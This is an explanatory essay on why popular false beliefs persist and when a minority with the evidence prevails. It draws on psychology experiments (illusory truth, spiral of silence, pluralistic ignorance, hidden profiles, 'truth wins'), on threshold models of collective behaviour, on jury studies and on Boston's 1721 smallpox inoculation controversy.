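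They tested the model in a study of 1,250 Americans and 96 controversies in science, politics, morality and religion. After participants learned how many people disagreed with them, about three-quarters of responses showed no change of belief. On every issue, more than half of the public did not share the participant's view, yet participants reported that the disagreement made them question their view in only about one response in eight. Distrust of the polls explains little of this. Among people who trusted the polls, 14% questioned their views, compared with 11% of those who didn't.

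In a similar experiment with 813 people, 74% said that learning about the disagreement didn't change their opinion. Another 13% became neutral until they had more evidence, 7% moved towards the other side and 5% moved further away from it.

In Oktar and Lombrozo's *Mechanisms of Belief Persistence in the Face of Societal Disagreement*, 356 Americans explained in their own words whether the disagreement made them question their view, and 86% gave no sign that it did. Where the researchers could classify the explanation, 57% said the other side had worse evidence or judgement, and this was especially common on scientific questions. On religious questions, people more often said nobody could know. But more than a third of the answers were too vague to interpret, and people may not know why they keep a belief. *Ideological Differences in Paths to Persistence*, a study of 2,000 Americans, found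 that liberals and conservatives kept their beliefs at similar rates, although conservatives relied more on the idea that an issue is subjective or unknowable.

None of these people needed a majority behind them to keep their beliefs. But they learned only how many people disagreed, so these experiments don't show how they would have responded to evidence about the issue. Many of the issues also had no factual answer.

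Majority support probably makes two of the paths easier to take. Dissenters are easier to dismiss as ignorant when there are few of them, and people lose more friends by changing their minds when most of their friends hold the belief. People may also think they have majority support when they don't. Sixteen participants in the main study believed that the Earth takes one day to go round the Sun. On average, they guessed that 24% of Americans did not share this view, but the real figure was 82%.

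### Hearing it again

A belief that most people hold will usually come up in conversation more often than its rivals, and repetition makes a statement seem truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early demonstration from 1977, in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate the truth of statements, including the false claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. When the participants rated more statements two and four weeks later, they gave higher ratings to those they had already seen, whether true or false.

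The usual explanation is that people find familiar statements easier to process and take this ease as a sign of truth. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they found that repetition raised ratings of truth by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

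The number of people repeating a claim doesn't seem to affect how much the repetition increases belief in it. Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, showed 229 participants news headlines, each next to a photo of someone who had shared it. Some headlines appeared three times with the same person, and others appeared once with each of three people. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants later rated the truth of headlines repeated by one person at 3.81, those repeated by three people at 3.79, and new headlines at 3.66. Most participants had only a vague memory of how many people had shared each headline, but even the third who remembered best rated the two kinds of repeated headline about the same. So did participants in another experiment, where the three people each worded the news differently. As far as this effect is concerned, a majority helps a belief by repeating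 it more often, which one person could also do.

Pillai and Fazio's headlines were all true. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) tested conspiracy theories and false trivia on 296 Americans, using the same scale. Seeing a statement once before raised the average rating of the conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 and of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. Participants still leaned towards calling both kinds false. However, *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* shows that prior knowledge doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition.

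Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, and Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, still found this effect a month after people first saw the statements, though it had shrunk. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. The statements seemed truer the more often they appeared, although each repetition added less than the one before.

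These diminishing returns limit the majority's advantage. Suppose nine-tenths of a town believe something false and everyone mentions their view equally often. A newcomer hears the falsehood nine times for every time she hears the truth. But the first few repetitions produce most of the increase in belief, and the truth benefits from repetition too, since Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in its effect on true and false statements. Repetition still favors the falsehood, but by much less than nine to one.

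The size of the effect also depends on what people are doing when they first meet the claim.

| Condition | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 |
| News headlines only | 0.17 |
| More than a week between first exposure and test | 0.25 |
| Participants judged whether the statement was true when they first saw it | 0.10 |
| Participants saw signs that the statement was false | −0.18 |

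The negative figure means that repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. Ye and colleagues found that telling people afterwards that a statement had been false worked especially well, while labelling it false did little, although both results rest on only a few experiments. Repetition therefore sustains a false belief better among people who have never heard the evidence against it than among people who have just seen the belief refuted. All these experiments concern claims about the world, mostly factual ones, so they bear more directly on false beliefs than most research on silence and conformity does.

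### One voice that sounds like many

Repetition can also mislead people about how popular an opinion is. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (2007), Weaver, Garcia and colleagues asked 177 students to read comments from an invented focus group of New Jersey homeowners. The comments supported preserving the state's open space. The students then estimated what share of all New Jersey homeowners agreed.

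Students who read one comment guessed 57%. Those who read three comments by three homeowners guessed 72%, and those who read the same three comments by one homeowner guessed 66%. Repetition by one homeowner therefore had about 60% of the effect of agreement among three. The result held among students who remembered how many people they had heard from, so losing track of who was speaking doesn't explain it.

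Repetition may mislead people about what others believe even when it doesn't persuade them. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied two disinformation campaigns, one claiming that an American election was stolen and the other that a plot was behind the COVID-19 pandemic. They showed 1,200 people either unrelated posts, copies of the campaigns' posts or versions reworded by ChatGPT. Neither kind of repetition clearly raised belief in the false claims across the whole group, but people who saw the reworded posts gave slightly higher estimates of how many others accepted the broader false stories. The exact copies had no reliable effect on these estimates, but the difference between the copies and the reworded posts wasn't reliable either.

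A person who overestimates support for a false belief may go along with it because she thinks so many people are probably right, or because she doubts it but expects trouble if she says so.

### When doubters keep quiet

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann built a theory of public opinion on the second reason. In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), she proposed that people fear isolation and constantly try to sense which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think they are on the losing side speak up less. This makes their side look weaker than it is and discourages others who agree, and the cycle repeats until one opinion dominates public conversation. To measure willingness to speak, she asked people whether they would discuss a controversial topic with a stranger on a long train journey.

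Later research supports the first step but suggests the effect is small. In *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. People who thought others shared their opinion were more willing to express it, but the correlation was only 0.10. That is roughly what one would see if 55% of people who felt supported spoke up, compared with 45% of those who didn't feel supported.

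Suppose 60% of people in a town hold one view, 40% hold the other, and everyone knows it. With those rates of speaking, the majority would account for about 65% of the voices in public. The minority would look slightly smaller than it is, but the town would still look divided. A spiral requires this distortion to reinforce itself over many rounds, and a survey that questions people once can't show whether it does. A correlation also can't show that feeling outnumbered silences people, since talkative people may discover more allies.

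Some effects are stronger than the average. Matthes and colleagues found the most silence when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them personally. These are the people whose disapproval would be hardest to live with. The theory therefore seems more plausible for a village or a workplace than for a conversation with a stranger on a train.

Most of this research concerns political opinions, and it measures whether people speak, not whether they change their minds. Silence can do more damage on a question of fact, because a person who hides her opinion also hides the evidence behind it. If the two engineers who tested the bolts say nothing, their colleagues never learn the test results, and the group is also missing two dissenting votes.

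### Misjudging what the neighbours think

Widespread silence can produce pluralistic ignorance, where most people misjudge what most others think. The best experimental evidence comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands had a large say in whether their wives worked. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh and asked them privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87% said yes, but most of the men underestimated how many other participants in the room agreed.

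The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. Interviews were also more common among the informed men's wives, at 6% compared with about 1%. There was no clear difference in how many had jobs.

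The researchers chose at random whom to inform, so the new information must have caused these differences. A single number changed what some of the men did, without any argument about whether women should work. This worked because most of the men already supported women working.

Misjudgements of this kind can be widespread. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk, 2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. It found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens would. People underestimated the figure in every country. Some of the gap may come from people exaggerating their own generosity, in which case their guesses were more accurate than they look.

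Both studies concern attitudes, and even the Saudi men's factual error was about other men's opinions. *Your opinion on climate change might not be as common as you think* (2013) comes closer to the question of false beliefs. For this study, Zoe Leviston, Iain Walker and Sarah Morwinski surveyed about 5,000 Australians twice, a year apart. People greatly overestimated how many others denied that the climate was changing. Those who most overestimated support for their own opinion were less likely to change it over the year. This fits the idea that imagined support makes beliefs persist, but people with firm opinions may also be more inclined to imagine that others agree.

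The Saudi result is compatible with Oktar and Lombrozo's finding that news about public opinion rarely changes anyone's mind, because the Saudi men didn't need to change their minds, only to learn that others agreed with them. Correcting a mistaken impression of what others think can lead people to express doubts they had hidden, but it has much less effect on people who sincerely believe something false. Pluralistic ignorance can therefore explain why a belief still dominates in public after most people have stopped believing it, but not why they believed it for so long.

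### Punishing people who are right

Some people who privately doubt a belief criticise those who openly reject it. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy suggested that these doubters do so to look sincere, because someone who merely agrees with the group might seem to be trying to fit in.

In one experiment, participants tasted wines and saw ratings, supposedly by other tasters, that didn't match how the wines tasted. One taster gave a more accurate rating. In another experiment, the group appeared to admire a nearly incomprehensible academic text, and one person disagreed. Many participants went along with the group. When asked to evaluate the other members, those who had gone along criticised the dissenter more in public than in private, even though the dissenter's opinion was much like their own.

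A third study found that people who enforce a norm seem more sincere to others. So when someone attacks a dissenter to hide her own doubts, others see the attack as further evidence that the belief has real support. They may then feel more pressure to agree, and perhaps to attack the next dissenter.

Whether a few true believers can start this process depends on how many others people can see. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) simulated a population in which a small number of true believers supported a norm that everyone else opposed. The norm didn't spread when everyone could see everyone else, because its supporters were obviously few. When people saw only their immediate neighbours, a cluster of believers could look like a local majority, and the norm could spread from there until nearly everyone obeyed and enforced it.

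The experiments are closer to questions of fact than the Saudi study is, since a wine can taste of vinegar and a text can make no sense. But judgements of wine and prose are partly matters of taste, and the participants had no stake in the outcome. The experiments show that, after a few minutes among strangers, people will punish someone they agree with. No comparable experiment has shown that such punishment makes a false factual belief last for years.

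### Ten people and their thresholds

The economist Timur Kuran combined several of these ideas in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), which describes preference falsification, or hiding one's real views under social pressure. Kuran argued that a person's public statement rarely affects the outcome of a controversy, so she mostly weighs the discomfort of lying against the social penalty for honesty. That penalty shrinks as more people speak out. Once it is smaller than the discomfort of lying, she speaks out too.

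In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled groups in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. His main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to dissent.

Suppose ten villagers say in public that a bridge is unsafe, although all ten have read the engineers' report and privately think it is safe. Each villager has a threshold, which is the number of others who must say the bridge is safe before he or she will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The villager with a threshold of 0 speaks first, and the villager with a threshold of 1 then joins her. Two people are enough for the next villager, and eventually all ten have said that the bridge is safe.

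Now suppose that the villager with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first villager still speaks out, but nobody joins her, because everyone else is waiting to hear from at least two people. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten villagers still know that the bridge is safe, but nine of them go on saying that it isn't. A visitor would conclude that people in the first village had accepted the report and people in the second had ignored it.

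Dissent can stop spreading because people underestimate how many others dissent, or because dissenters are criticised. If each villager in the original group notices one dissenter fewer than there are, the villager with a threshold of 1 thinks that nobody has spoken and stays silent, so dissent spreads no further than the first villager. The same happens if neighbours start to criticise dissenters and everyone except the first villager now needs one more ally than before.

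This explains how a false belief can last for years in public and then collapse within days. The second village might stay as it is indefinitely, however many new reports the engineers publish, because the villagers already accept what the reports say. Then the timid villager retires and cares a little less about his neighbours' opinion. His threshold falls back to 1, and within a short time all ten are saying that the bridge is safe, though no one has learned anything new about it. If an engineer published another report that week, people would probably think the report had caused the change.

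An information cascade can also collapse suddenly, but for a different reason. People in a cascade are unsure, so a little public evidence can change their minds, whereas the villagers have already made up their minds and need to hear other people dissent.

Kuran's main historical case was the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised most observers. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he cited a survey by Noelle-Neumann's Allensbach Institute, conducted in East Germany a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Asked whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier, only 5% of respondents said yes, 18% said yes but not so quickly, and 76% said they were completely surprised. People tend to think in hindsight that they saw things coming, so the true level of surprise may have been even higher.

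The survey fits Kuran's account, since people who all hide their discontent will be surprised to learn how widespread it is. But it concerns political loyalties rather than factual beliefs, and other explanations fit too. Some East Germans may have changed their minds during 1989, and protesting became less risky once it was clear that Soviet troops would not intervene. The model is also hard to test. Nobody can observe a person's threshold before that person acts, and Kuran accepted that such revolutions would therefore continue to surprise people. After the event, one can find a set of thresholds to match almost any outcome.

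The villagers in the example all know the truth, so the false belief is easy to overturn once enough of them speak. Kuran argued that this private knowledge doesn't last. People who hide their doubts also stop discussing the reasons for them, so children and newcomers hear the popular view without the objections, and many come to believe it sincerely. If the ten villagers never mention the engineers' report, the next generation will grow up thinking the bridge is unsafe and may not know the report exists. A dissenter will then have no hidden allies and will have to convince people with the evidence itself.

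## What happens in a group when only one member has the decisive evidence?

A dissenter who can rely only on evidence persuades some groups easily and others hardly at all. In many groups, a potential dissenter doesn't realise that she should dissent, because each member knows only part of the case against the majority's view.

Suppose three managers are choosing between two candidates for a job. Candidate A has six strengths and candidate B has four, all equally important. All three managers know B's four strengths, but each knows only two of A's, which the other managers don't know. Each manager therefore prefers B. A would lose however their votes were counted, and the managers can discover that A is better only by sharing what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a group task in which members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

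### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave 228 students descriptions of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, B and C had four, and all three had four bad points each. Some students read the full descriptions. The rest read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, though the four members of each group together had all eight. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have different information.

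| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions | 67% | 83% |
| Partial descriptions that favoured B | 25% | 24% |
| Partial descriptions, half favouring B and half favouring C | 21% | 12% |

Stasser and Titus had expected the split between B and C to make groups search harder, but it didn't. Most groups chose whoever had the most supporters at the start. Of the 25 groups that began with three members against one, 24 chose the majority's candidate. Seven partly informed groups chose A, but each included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

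When these students listed what they remembered after the discussion, they recalled more of the winner's good points than before, but not clearly more of his bad ones. Most of them hadn't read the bad points, so the discussion should have taught them some.

A was "best" only in having more of the traits that other students had rated desirable, so choosing B wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the researchers randomly assigned students to the versions, so the large gap between 83% and the other two figures must come from how they distributed the information.

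A meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report two of the meta-analysis's correlations. The quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with how much of their separate information members pooled, and at 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on such information. Sharing the facts therefore seems to matter more than having them dominate the discussion. But the correlations don't prove that sharing caused the better decisions, because careful groups may both share more and decide better.

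### Why facts that everyone knows take over

A fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. Suppose each manager mentions 30% of what she knows. Each of A's strengths then comes up with probability 0.3, and each of B's with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. On average, the managers will mention 2.6 of B's strengths and 1.8 of A's.

Even a manager who ignores repetition and counts only distinct facts will probably still choose B. She hears an average of 1.2 new strengths of A from her colleagues, which brings her total to 3.2, compared with four for B. Her colleagues would have to mention more than half of what they know before her count favoured A. In practice they may mention even fewer of A's strengths. Stasser and Titus argue that people tend to recall and offer facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

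Memory errors add to the problem. In an experiment described in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups usually chose the worse option, even though members had the same preferences and could earn money by choosing well. This happened mainly because members misremembered facts. The others usually corrected a member who misremembered a fact everyone had read, but they could not do so when only she had read it.

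People also judge new facts by the opinion they have already formed. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that this alone would make almost half of groups fail, even if members told each other everything. They also describe experiments by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of participants who didn't know the other members' preferences found the best option, compared with 28% of those who knew them. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded when members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they began with preferences.

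A member whose evidence contradicts the group's preference may also lose standing by sharing it. In another of Mojzisch's experiments, people thought more highly of a partner who gave them information supporting their own preference. Pfänder and colleagues similarly found that agreement makes people look competent.

Talking longer won't help a group decide better if members spend the time on what they all know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they decided.

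### When one person is enough

A lone member who is right is much more likely to persuade the group if she can prove it. In one puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say they can't tell because they don't know whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

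In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier had students try this puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Only 22% solved it alone. But all 11 groups with at least one member who had solved it adopted the right answer, and in five of them a single member persuaded companions who all agreed on the same wrong answer. The researchers excluded another group that had such a member but decided that some people, such as widowers, might count as neither married nor unmarried.

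The members who were right didn't persuade their groups by sounding more confident. In four of the 11 groups, the most confident member had a wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues also tested the argument in print, on people who had never met its author. Of 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% switched after reading a single argument for the right one, and the most confident were no harder to persuade. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer.

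In a follow-up, participants read an argument for each answer, and 42% of those who were wrong switched to the right one. The researchers then changed the puzzle so that "can't tell" was correct, but kept both arguments. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by the argument for "yes", so its wording can't have persuaded people before.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called this pattern "truth wins". It requires a demonstrable answer, one that others can recognise as correct once someone explains it. Members must agree on the relevant logic or mathematics and have enough information, and the person who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to explain the answer. Massolo and Traversi describe Laughlin's scheme in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*. In it, the harder an answer is to demonstrate,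 the more initial supporters it needs. One supporter is enough for a proof, some problems need two, and a pure matter of judgement needs about two-thirds of the group.

Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that involved finding a rule. The groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only as good as the second best at recognising correct ones. This is probably because a single counterexample can refute a rule, whereas the right rule may be one of several that fit the examples so far. Someone who has found it may therefore need an ally to persuade the others.

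### Two people who called blue slides green

The psychologist Serge Moscovici argued that a minority without proof can still influence people if it is consistent. In 1969, he and two colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were confederates who called every slide green. The four real participants said "green" 8.4% of the time, compared with 0.25% for people in groups without confederates. When the confederates called only two-thirds of the slides green, the figure was 1.25%.

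Consistency clearly mattered, but the effect was less than a quarter of the 36.8% that Asch found with a majority. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Moscovici's minority was also wrong and gave no reasons, so we can learn little from the experiment about how a minority with good evidence would do.

In 1994, Wendy Wood and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 97 studies of minority influence. Minorities had the most effect on people's private answers to questions only indirectly related to the one under discussion. They had less effect on answers to the question itself, whether private or public. Wood and colleagues suggested that people avoid siding with a group they see as deviant. If so, a dissenter may affect how others think while the majority looks as large as before.

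The psychologist Charlan Nemeth claimed that dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. She and Julianne Kwan had people look for words in strings of letters, after telling them that either most people or only a few had first noticed a word spelled backwards. Those who thought most people had done so mostly read backwards too, while the others read in several directions and found more words. But having more ideas helps mainly when each one is easy to check, as a word is.

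In hidden-profile tasks, which are a harder test, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2002) found that groups with a dissenting minority used more unshared information, although their decisions improved less consistently. Groups in which every member preferred a different option did better than groups with a simple minority. Stasser and Titus, by contrast, found that divided groups did no better than others. The results may differ because someone in Brodbeck and colleagues' most divided groups supported the best option from the start, whereas Stasser and Titus's groups usually argued over the two weaker options, B and C.

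Assigning someone to disagree can also help. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. They warn that the conflict could make a good decision harder to carry out, and that the benefit may shrink when the profile is more deeply hidden.

### After the first ballot

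Jurors all hear the same testimony, so a dissenting juror usually has a different interpretation of the evidence rather than extra facts. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries, largely from interviews with jurors. In 146 of them, the first ballot was split with a majority on one side. The majority's verdict became final in about 87% of those cases, the jury failed to agree in about 9%, and the minority persuaded the majority in only about 4%.

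The evidence usually favours one side, and most jurors will usually see which, so many of the minorities in these juries were probably wrong. The figures therefore don't show that majorities bullied them into giving way. Nobody knows the correct verdicts, so the study can't measure how often a juror with the better argument lost. Mercier and Morin cite an analysis of American jury decisions by Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod, which suggests that minorities have more influence than their numbers alone would give them, even if they rarely reverse a verdict.

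In experiments, evenly split mock juries acquit more often than they convict. A likely reason is that jurors who favour acquittal need only establish a reasonable doubt, which is easier than proving guilt.

### A puzzle for two hundred people

Discussion makes people less independent, which ought to make a majority vote less accurate. Mercier and Claidière tested this in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (2021) with 1,958 visitors to science fairs in 11 French towns, in groups of about 20 to 200. Everyone thought about one problem in silence for five minutes, then spent ten minutes discussing it with the people sitting around them.

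After discussion, the share of correct answers rose from 12% to 84% for the puzzle about Paul and Linda, and from 41% to 91% for a problem about the price of a sweet and a baguette. Thirteen groups worked on these two problems. The majority was right in only two of them before discussion and in all 13 afterwards. The poor results before discussion fit Condorcet's theorem, which predicts that a majority vote will probably be wrong when individual voters usually are. Discussion ended the voters' independence, but it made most of them able to answer correctly.

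Discussion improved accuracy less when nobody could prove the answer. When six groups estimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building (73), discussion made every group's average more accurate, but the typical person's error fell only from 55 to 48. For the number of goals in the 2010 football World Cup, the typical error fell from 96 to 52, but the groups' averages became no more accurate overall, because people had mostly dropped extreme guesses that already cancelled out in the average.

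Everyone in this experiment eventually discussed the problem, so extra thinking time could explain some of the improvement. An earlier experiment, reported by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, included a comparison without discussion. The right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

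### Can the listeners check?

Most of these results depend on whether listeners can check the minority's reasons. Someone who hears the solution to the puzzle about Linda can work through both possibilities and doesn't have to trust the speaker. A manager who hears about an unfamiliar strength of candidate A has to take her colleague's word for it and then decide, without an agreed rule, how much it matters. The people who called blue slides green gave no reasons for their answer.

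This explanation doesn't account for every failure. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes an experiment in which students discussed a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, and others believed they didn't. When the crucial clues weren't given to every member, the groups that thought they could solve the case identified the murderer more often. The clues were equally checkable for both kinds of groups, so groups also need a reason to look for a decisive fact.

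A group can also adopt a confident member's wrong answer even when the right one can be proved. Trouche and colleagues gave groups of 10-year-olds three arithmetic problems. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups in which somebody had the right answer adopted it. The third was about a collector who buys and sells the same stamp more than once. Adding and subtracting the payments gives the answer, yet only eight of 13 such groups adopted it. Trouche and colleagues also cite a study of pairs solving easy maths problems. In 12 pairs the more confident person was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Another study they cite found that people who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they weren't confident.

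Massolo and Traversi's results look like a bigger problem. They asked groups of Argentine students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically from their premises, a question that logic can settle. When only one member had been right beforehand, the group was right 27% of the time. In a second study, with arguments about abortion, such groups were right in seven of 17 cases (41%).

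The researchers nevertheless conclude that "truth wins" describes the first study well, while majority rule better describes the second. But their measure for the first study also counts groups whose majority was right from the start. Lone members' success rates give no sign that a political topic made persuasion harder, although 17 cases are too few to be sure.

These lone members probably did badly partly because they had only two answers to choose from, so some may have been right by luck and had no explanation to offer. Trouche and colleagues avoided this by counting people as correct only if they could justify their answer. Most of the failures in the first study also involved an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. To show that such an argument is invalid, someone has to imagine a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and few people look for one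 when they already believe the conclusion.

Listeners also need the right concepts. In a study by Iris Levin and Sara Druyan that Trouche and colleagues discuss, 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after talking about it. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, which the children had probably never learned, so the more sensible arguments may have supported the wrong answer.

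Other engineers could repeat the two engineers' tests on the bridge's bolts. But colleagues don't always accept evidence they could check, as Ignaz Semmelweis found when he urged doctors to disinfect their hands. Most of the public could neither repeat the tests nor interpret the results, so they would have to decide whom to trust.

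## When did popular opinion overrule the few who had the evidence?

Laboratory groups meet for only an hour or so, with no lives at stake. Historical disputes show what happens when the argument lasts for years and lives depend on it, although people tend to remember the cases in which the minority turned out to be right.

### Boston, 1721

Smallpox broke out in Boston in April 1721, after an absence of nearly two decades. Cotton Mather, a Puritan minister, urged the town's doctors to try inoculation, which meant putting a little matter from a smallpox patient's sores into a cut in a healthy person's skin. This usually caused a mild case of the disease, followed by immunity. (Vaccination, which uses a different and much milder virus, came at the end of the century.)

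Mather first heard of inoculation from Onesimus, a West African man he held as a slave, who had undergone it and showed him the scar. He later read similar reports by two physicians in Constantinople. When he questioned other Africans in Boston, they described the same operation, and he stressed that they had not conferred. He was arguing that independent reports agreed, and the argument was fairly good, since West Africans and doctors in Constantinople were unlikely to share a source.

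Only one of Boston's doctors, Zabdiel Boylston, was willing to try inoculation. According to the Partnership of Historic Bostons' *Anti-vaxxers and the smallpox debate of 1721*, he began on June 26 with three people: his youngest son, an enslaved man called Jack, and Jack's son.

Most of the town seems to have opposed inoculation, though nobody polled it. The printer James Franklin, whose *New-England Courant* published many attacks on the practice, complained that a rival paper had called "the greatest Part of the Town" liars for opposing it. The National Humanities Center's *Inoculate for Smallpox?* includes his complaint and letters in which opponents gave their reasons. One thought that God sent epidemics as punishment and that people should respond by repenting. Another asked why a healthy person should make himself ill to avoid a disease he might never catch, and warned that he would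 infect his neighbours. Mather answered the point about never catching it by writing that a man whose neighbour's house is on fire an inch and a half away does not sit still just because his own isn't burning yet.

William Douglass, the only physician in Boston with a medical degree, led the opposition. Anyone judging by qualifications would have sided with him and the crowd against a minister and an apprentice-trained doctor. Douglass also had a reasonable case at first. When he attacked inoculation in July, Boylston had been trying it for less than a month, and by Douglass's account Boylston's son had barely survived. The other evidence was hearsay from abroad, and Douglass held that medicine should rest on repeated observation of patients. He was much less reasonable in dismissing the African witnesses as liars because of their race.

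In July, the selectmen, who governed the town, ordered Boylston to stop, but he carried on. American Heritage's *1721 Two Hundred Seventy-five Years Ago* describes mobs with ropes threatening to hang both men. At about three in the morning on November 14, someone threw a crude grenade through a window of Mather's house into the room where his nephew was staying. It failed to explode. The attached note called Mather a dog and promised to "Enoculate you with this".

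### Six deaths among 282 patients

The James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* reports that, by the final count, 844 of the 5,759 Bostonians who caught smallpox naturally died (14.7%), compared with six of the 282 who were inoculated (2.1%). James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society in London, gathered similar figures in England. Another James Lind Library article reports that by 1726 he had counted 2,848 deaths among 17,151 natural cases, about one in six, and ten suspected deaths among 481 people inoculated, about one in 48.

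The two groups of Bostonians behind this sevenfold difference were not alike. Opponents complained that inoculators turned away pregnant women and the sick, so their patients were already healthier. The London apothecary Isaac Massey added that inoculated patients got better care. He guessed that if everyone were treated equally well, only about one in 40 people who caught smallpox naturally would die, which would have removed most of inoculation's advantage. Massey had no data for that guess, and his objection was stronger in England, where the early patients were mostly rich. Boylston stated in his book's title that he had inoculated "all sorts of persons", and Jurin noted that New England's inoculators had taken people whether or not they were healthy.

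The comparison also assumes that everyone would have caught smallpox. Inoculation almost always caused an infection, but a person who declined it might never catch the disease. On these figures, inoculation was the safer choice for anyone whose chance of catching smallpox was above about one in seven (2.1 ÷ 14.7). More than half of Boston's roughly 10,500 residents caught it. It killed about 8% of all residents, even though many were immune from an earlier epidemic.

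Some errors made inoculation look more dangerous than it was. At least four of the six people who died had caught smallpox before they were inoculated, according to American Heritage. Without those four, the death rate would fall below 1%.

The opponents' best argument was that inoculated patients could infect others, and the death rates don't account for this. Without inoculation, about 23 of the 282 patients would have died if they had faced the same risk of catching smallpox and dying as anyone else in town, and about 41 if they had all caught it. Six did die, so inoculation saved between about 17 and 35 of them. The town as a whole would have gained nothing if only that many people had died after catching smallpox from the patients.

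Douglass believed that something like this had happened. *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox*, an 1811 letter in a medical journal, sets out his evidence. The epidemic of 1702 had spread slowly over ten to twelve months, killing fewer than 400 people and never more than 80 in a month. In October 1721 alone, 411 people died, according to Research History. Yet inoculation can hardly have caused most of the 1721 epidemic. By early October, a house-to-house count had found 2,757 people who had fallen ill, while Mather reported only a little over 60 inoculations by the end of that month. Smallpox had also been spreading for about two months before Boylston began inoculating.

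Mather's side also overstated its case. In November, an unsigned letter in the *Courant* claimed that nobody had ever died of inoculation. Weeks earlier, another supporter, probably Mather, had acknowledged one death and blamed it on an earlier infection.

It is hard to know how many deaths the opposition to inoculation caused. If all 5,759 people who caught smallpox naturally had been inoculated instead and had died at the inoculated patients' rate, about 120 would have died rather than 844. The difference, about 720 deaths, is an upper limit because it assumes that inoculation alone explains the lower death rate and that Boston had enough inoculators for thousands of patients.

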